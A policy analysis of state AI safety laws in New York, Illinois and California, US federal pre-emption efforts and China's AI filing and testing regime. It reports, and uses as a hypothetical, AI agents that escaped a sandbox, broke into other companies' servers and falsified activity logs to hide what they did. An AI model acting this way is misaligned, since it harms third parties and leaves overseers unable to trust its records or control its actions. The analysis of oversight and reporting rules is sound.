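New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite much of it. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

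New York's final law is very close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The clearest difference for developers is that New York gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

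New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to administer the law. The office receives incident reports and can write rules and enforce parts of the law. The state's attorney general enforces other parts. Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says that large developers must register by filing a disclosure statement with the office and each pay a share of its running costs. The office will publish annual reports on AI safety from 2028.

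The original bill would have let New York's attorney general read companies' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Under the amended law, the new office receives developers' safety reports instead.

The funding may be New York's most useful addition. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters (2025) that a law's effect depends heavily on how officials enforce it and what resources they have. California gave the job to its emergency agency and attorney general, who both have many other duties. New York will have staff who supervise AI developers and a register of those companies.

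### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. The bill, which the state senate passed 52 to 5, also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*.

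The Illinois audits are annual and start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must also publish a safety framework starting in 2028, while the disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect in 2027. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will oversee the law. An official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says the law sets requirements for auditors' access and for keeping, reporting and publishing the audit results.

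Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier state laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves. An auditor could check a company's internal records to see whether staff ran the tests promised in its published framework. But a company with an undemanding framework might pass easily. The company also hires its own auditor, who may hope to be rehired the following year.

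California tried to address the quality of AI auditors with two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognise "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and systems. An earlier version would have given this work to a new state commission, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

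Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework in his bill, SB 813, as voluntary, so a developer can still refuse an assessment in California. The two laws could matter more if California later made audits compulsory, or if developers used Californian auditors to meet the Illinois requirement.

### Reporting a break-in

Suppose a large developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its models escaped from a sandbox during a hacking test and copied files from another company's servers. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was $2 million. The developer would have to check the incident against SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

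- **Access to a frontier model's weights** counts only if someone gained it without authorisation and it led to death or injury. The model copied ordinary files, so this does not apply.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** needs more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control** probably did occur, but it counts only if it caused death or injury.
- **Deception of the developer** counts if the model used it to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not count in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

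If the model hacked another company without deceiving its developer, the developer does not have to report the incident to California. It might mention the hack in its next summary of risks from internal use, but that summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services and is confidential. The public would learn of the hack only if someone chose to disclose it or another law required disclosure. California's data breach law, for example, might require the hacked company to disclose the theft.

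If the model also falsified its activity logs to hide what it was doing, the developer would find it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report. If the incident qualified, the developer would have until 16 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services the date, what happened, why the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. The report would be exempt from public records requests, so the public would see it only as part of an anonymised annual total. If the break-in had disabled a hospital's equipment and put patients in imminent danger, the developer would have had to alert a suitable authority by 2 March.

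In New York, the developer would have to report the falsified logs to the state's new office by 4 March. But New York's list of reportable incidents closely follows California's, so the break-in without deception would probably not need a report there either. The office could issue rules to clarify borderline cases, but an agency normally can't change a definition in a statute. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches that does not require anyone to be hurt.

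OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED gives the exclusion for safety tests as one reason.

The office may have settled the question too early. Later that month, METR reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds much more like deception of the developer. The exclusion is also narrower than KQED suggests, since it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. California would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The office also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

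*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators softened the bill after pressure from industry. The final text treats the theft of model weights inconsistently. The whistleblower section counts a theft as a critical safety incident if it damages property, but the reporting section requires that it cause death or injury. An employee could therefore warn the state about a theft that the company had no duty to report.

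OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would improve the chances of noticing a break-in, but the proposal as quoted does not say that developers should have to report one.

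### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites rather than filing them with a state office, and California has not published a list of companies that have complied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Some frameworks were public, so she probably meant that nobody had checked whether companies were complying.

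The number of incidents that developers reported in 2026 is also unknown, because the reports are confidential and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027. Snow's statement shows only that the state did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures about Anthropic's and Meta's models, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website.

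In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the earliest public accusation under the law. It said OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for any model with that rating. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

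A company that writes its own rules can benefit from making them vague. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the framework before releasing the model. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for breaking a framework, so a court might not have accepted ambiguity as a defence. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

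California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena about it and other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In his announcement, Bonta did not mention SB 53 or accuse OpenAI of breaking it. A separate group of 15 states led by Iowa, including Texas and Utah, is seeking information from the company, according to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

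In 2026, the attorney general's investigative powers were more useful to California than its new reporting duty. He could demand answers about the Hugging Face attack even though OpenAI had not been obliged to report it. But an attorney general can only investigate incidents he knows about, and Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made this one public.

### Disclosure without access to models

If a developer wrote in its transparency report that a new model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, California could not test the model to check the claim. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues more broadly that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

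The main defence of SB 53 is that governments do not yet know enough to write good safety standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It argues that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials a basis for checking it. It accepts that California still needs better evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Several people who wrote or advised on the report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

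The events of 2026 give this argument some support. The break-ins happened inside companies during training and testing. Records, staff and incident reports are better sources for that kind of problem than tests of a finished model, and they can also reveal whether a company ignored warnings.

But outsiders need a legal right to see those records. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it responded. A compulsory audit could cover those questions if Illinois gives auditors broad enough access, but the first audits are more than a year away.

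Documents are a poor substitute for testing a model's capabilities. For example, OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-6 Astra was more favourable than the UK institute's findings. The transparency reports California requires would have contained only the company's account, or its summary of outside testers' findings.

On the 0 to 3 scale, California scores 0 for access. It scores 2 for information because developers have legal duties to disclose, but the state has not yet forced an unwilling developer to disclose anything. It scores 2 for sanctions because the attorney general can seek penalties but has not yet won any under SB 53. It scores 2 for exit because a developer could escape the law only by giving up its users in California, and none is known to have done so. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the three state laws effectively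 reach every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever people in those states can use the models.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could remove these duties through pre-emption, where a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried several ways to pre-empt state laws like these.

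In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, in Executive Order 14365, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The task force began work in January 2026, but other steps, including the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, had stalled by May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

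An executive order can direct federal lawyers and some federal spending but cannot repeal a state law, so the White House asked Congress for legislation in March 2026. It proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A law with that wording would threaten SB 53, which applies to developers.

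In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, in exchange for tougher federal duties. Large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have written the US institute into law and given it $300 million over three years, an average of $100 million a year, which is ten times its 2026 allocation.

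The pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan proposed replacing that clause with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text of the new version was not yet public.

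Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, shortly after New York's law takes effect.

Technology companies object mainly to the cost of following different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that this burden falls hardest on small firms and may drive some services out of certain states. The argument is weaker against SB 53 and the two laws like it than against AI laws in general, because the three are closely alike and apply most of their duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator planning a similar law in Utah, told the same panel that a three-year freeze was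 too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that some state AI laws are already invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its own AI law with a weaker one in May, before a court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

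As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act. California was considering stronger rules. On 18 November it published recommendations for safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and state powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

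## How does China's compulsory filing compare?

A company must complete a government filing before offering its own chatbot to the Chinese public. California and the EU make developers disclose information about new models but don't make them wait for approval. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

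### Algorithm filing and service filing

"Filing" can mean two separate procedures in China. The older one, in force since March 2022, requires companies to file algorithms that recommend, rank or select online content if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Rules on "deep synthesis" extended this duty in January 2023 to services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual characters. The law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) that the 2023 rules also bind companies that only supply the technology.

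The newer procedure covers whole services and comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. The CAC issued the measures jointly with six other central regulators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

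Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law firm's guide to the system, says that completing one procedure does not excuse a company from the other. A public chatbot that could influence opinion also needs a security assessment. Products that only call another company's filed model go through a lighter procedure called registration.

| Procedure | When a company needs it | What officials look at |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Its recommendation or generation service could influence opinion or mobilise people | The algorithm |
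| Service filing | It offers the public a service based on its own model or on one that nobody has filed | The model, its training data and its safety measures |
| Application registration | Its public product directly calls a filed model | Who runs the product, which model it uses and what it does |

A company can normally write its own prompts for a filed model or connect it to its own documents and still only need to register. If it fine-tunes the model so heavily that it controls what is effectively a new one, it may need a full filing. According to Mondaq, no public rule sets how much fine-tuning triggers that requirement.

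By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Ten months later, filed services had grown by two thirds to 1,245, and registered applications had more than doubled to 955. These figures are not counts of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

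### One application from start to finish

A Beijing company that has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot would go through these steps.

1. **It works out which procedures apply.** The chatbot is for the public and runs on a new model, so the company needs a service filing. It probably needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing too.
2. **It tests the service.** The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. It checks the training data, the model's answers and the safety measures against a technical standard.
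3. **It applies through the local CAC office.** Mondaq says companies generally have to explain where the model came from, what data they trained it on, what the service can do, and how they moderate content and control risks.
4. **It waits for the filing to go through.** The national CAC completes service filings, while local offices handle registrations. In Beijing, filing took two months on average by February 2026, after the city began giving applicants one-to-one guidance, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies there had filed 216 models, more than anywhere else in China.
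5. **It launches the chatbot.** The company has to display the model's name and filing number prominently. It may have to update the filing if it later changes the model or the product significantly.

If the company launches without filing, officials can warn it and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious, according to AGORA's text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. App stores also help enforce the rules. Huawei's store, for example, now checks whether generative AI apps have completed their filings.

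Foreign companies must also file. On 15 July 2026, the CAC announced filings for AI services that run on phones from seven brands, including Apple and Samsung, according to 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*.

### What the tests measure

The technical standard began as TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but its introduction says it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would have to convince officials in some other way. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) provides an English translation.

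Before testing, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out unacceptable answers, plus at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It must update these questions at least monthly, and a list of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords at least weekly. It then draws random samples and compares the results with fixed pass marks.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
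|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, scanned by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
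| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. This is partly because the 90% mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any filtering, and the finished service may do better. A sample of 1,000 also gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so a model slightly below the pass mark could pass by chance.

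The last test in the table stops companies from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The model should answer questions about China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The company needs at least 20 questions on each subject, although a specialised model can skip those outside its field.

An answer is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful false information. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover harm to individuals' rights, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

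The question bank gives most weight to political content and discrimination. Each of the 17 risks in these two groups needs at least 50 questions, while each of the other risks needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, including 850 on the first two groups. The company chooses how to divide the remaining 870 of the bank's 2,000 questions.

The 31 risks don't include a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. An assessor testing for terrorism or national security risks could include a question about growing a pathogen, but the standard doesn't require one. A full answer from the model would count as one of the hundred failures allowed.

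The Chinese method would not suit these dangers anyway. It grades a model's answers to check whether the model usually behaves acceptably, whereas UK AISI uses simulated networks to test what a model can do. A model that could take over a company's network would still pass the Chinese test if it declined to discuss hacking.

### Have the standards moved towards frontier risks?

The 2024 document covered these risks in slightly more detail than the 2025 standard that replaced it. AGORA's text of the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* told companies to watch for long-term risks from AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of this, so leaving the passage out of the 2025 standard probably changed little in practice.

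The new standard includes some technical security requirements. Companies must inspect their models for backdoors, check their code for vulnerabilities, watch for malicious inputs and keep training systems separate from those that serve customers. These measures protect the model from attackers and may make an accident less likely, but they don't show whether the model itself could attack others.

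Other Chinese rules have moved closer to covering frontier risks. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that covers ethics and risk assessment. That August, the government had published draft rules on ethics reviews that listed research that would need a second review by experts. The list included systems for steering public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems, the latter being the nearest the draft comes to addressing loss of control.

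In July 2026 the state planning agency said it would speed up work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Such a law could add tests for dangerous capabilities, but the agency's statement does not show that it will.

### What the state learns

The CAC uses filings to build a detailed record of which companies offer generative AI to the public, which models they use and how they control the output. California has no comparable list. The CAC can also trace an application to its underlying model, which would help it find every affected product if that model had a serious flaw.

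The Interim Measures also give officials a right to inspect. Companies must cooperate, provide technical support, and explain how their algorithms work and the source, scale and type of their training data. Officials and outside testers can also use the standard's methods, so the state does not have to accept a company's own results. Some local offices already check services after launch. Guangdong's office, for example, uses technical inspections, human review and visits.

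Even so, companies do much of the testing and write their own questions. They also helped to write the standard, much as Western developers helped to shape the EU's code of practice. The drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, alongside universities and government research bodies. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

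Companies in China have to report incidents much faster than under the EU's code of practice or California's SB 53, which mostly allow several days. Under rules from September 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial CAC office. Under a separate guide for generative AI, companies should report certain incidents immediately, such as those affecting more than 10,000 users. Mondaq's examples of serious incidents are large data leaks and grave violations of socialist core values, so the guide has the same priorities as the tests.

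### Enforcement in 2026

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI, whose first targets included unfiled models. By July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The total also includes products with weak filters, manipulated training data or missing labels, so it doesn't show how many companies had failed to file.

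Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two cases, published by the CAC in September, that involved missing security assessments. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions to several other companies' models. Officials warned it and ordered it to correct the problem. A company in Sichuan offered chat and image generation inside the messaging app WeChat without labelling the results as AI-generated. Officials had its service taken offline.

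Large companies have been penalised too, though less severely. In April the CAC had local officials summon the operators of three ByteDance products, warn them and order changes because the products did not label AI-generated content properly, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026) reports. ByteDance did not have to withdraw the products, which included Jianying, a popular video editor.

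The campaign's second phase focused on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by 2 September officials had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps. In its account of the first phase, the CAC also addressed cybersecurity, praising MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models. But none of the published cases involves a company that refused to let officials test a model for dangerous capabilities.

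### What falls outside the system

The Interim Measures do not cover research, development or use of a model that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a powerful model, test it and give it to its own staff without filing it. According to Mondaq, other laws on data, privacy and trade secrets still apply.

If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, as OpenAI's did, the developer might have had no reason to file the model beforehand. The cybersecurity rules could still require someone to report the break-in. A business that uses AI only internally is also outside the filing system, but adding a chatbot to its public website would bring it in.

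Filing also doesn't cover services offered only abroad. Publishing a model's weights alone doesn't count as running a public service, but anyone who uses an unfiled model to serve the Chinese public has to file it. The published evidence on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came from the British and American institutes, not from the CAC.

China's Ministry of Commerce separately regulates exports. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and some of these controls would also apply when a company deploys a model overseas, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported and that it would simplify the procedure for open-source releases. That month, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registrations to publish models and license them abroad. Like the American order against Anthropic,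 these controls concern who gets the technology and do not require a safety test.

### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest Chinese equivalent to UK AISI or the US institute. It is a coalition of existing research organisations, including Tsinghua University, formed around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It represents China in international AI safety discussions. China does not belong to NAAIMES, the international network of institutes.

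A company applies to the CAC, not the association, and can launch its chatbot without the association ever seeing it. The association's members may still have some influence through their other work, since Tsinghua helped draft the 2025 standard. But the filing rules give the association's researchers no power to keep a model off the market, whatever they discover about its hacking or biological abilities.

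### Strong leverage over a different problem

On the 0 to 3 scale, China scores 3 for information, sanctions and exit over public services. Officials have ordered one company to correct its failure to carry out a security assessment and have taken another company's service offline. China scores 2 for access because companies must cooperate with inspections, but no published case shows officials overriding a refusal. The exit score is based mainly on small companies, but Apple and Samsung also filed their services, which suggests that even very large foreign companies would rather comply than do without AI features in China.

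Supporters of strong regulation can find much to admire in China's system. Chinese officials can keep a developer's product off the market, while a British minister can ask the developer to be transparent. Mondaq says the filing system no longer exists only on paper. China has also shown that compulsory checks before launch need not halt an industry. ABC Color reports that companies completed 133 new filings in September and October 2026, and that more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June.

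The main objection is that the state uses this power largely to control what people can read. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, which introduces a draft standard for training data, notes that the standard counts censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. Filing may protect users from fraud, discrimination and leaks of personal data, but approval is very little evidence of whether a service could help an attacker.

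The objection is about the tests, which the CAC could change fairly easily. It already has a filing system, a right to inspect and the power to suspend a service, so it could require hacking or biology tests without companies' consent. It would need testers who could run them, and probably access to versions of the models without safeguards. It would also need a new rule to cover models that companies use only internally.
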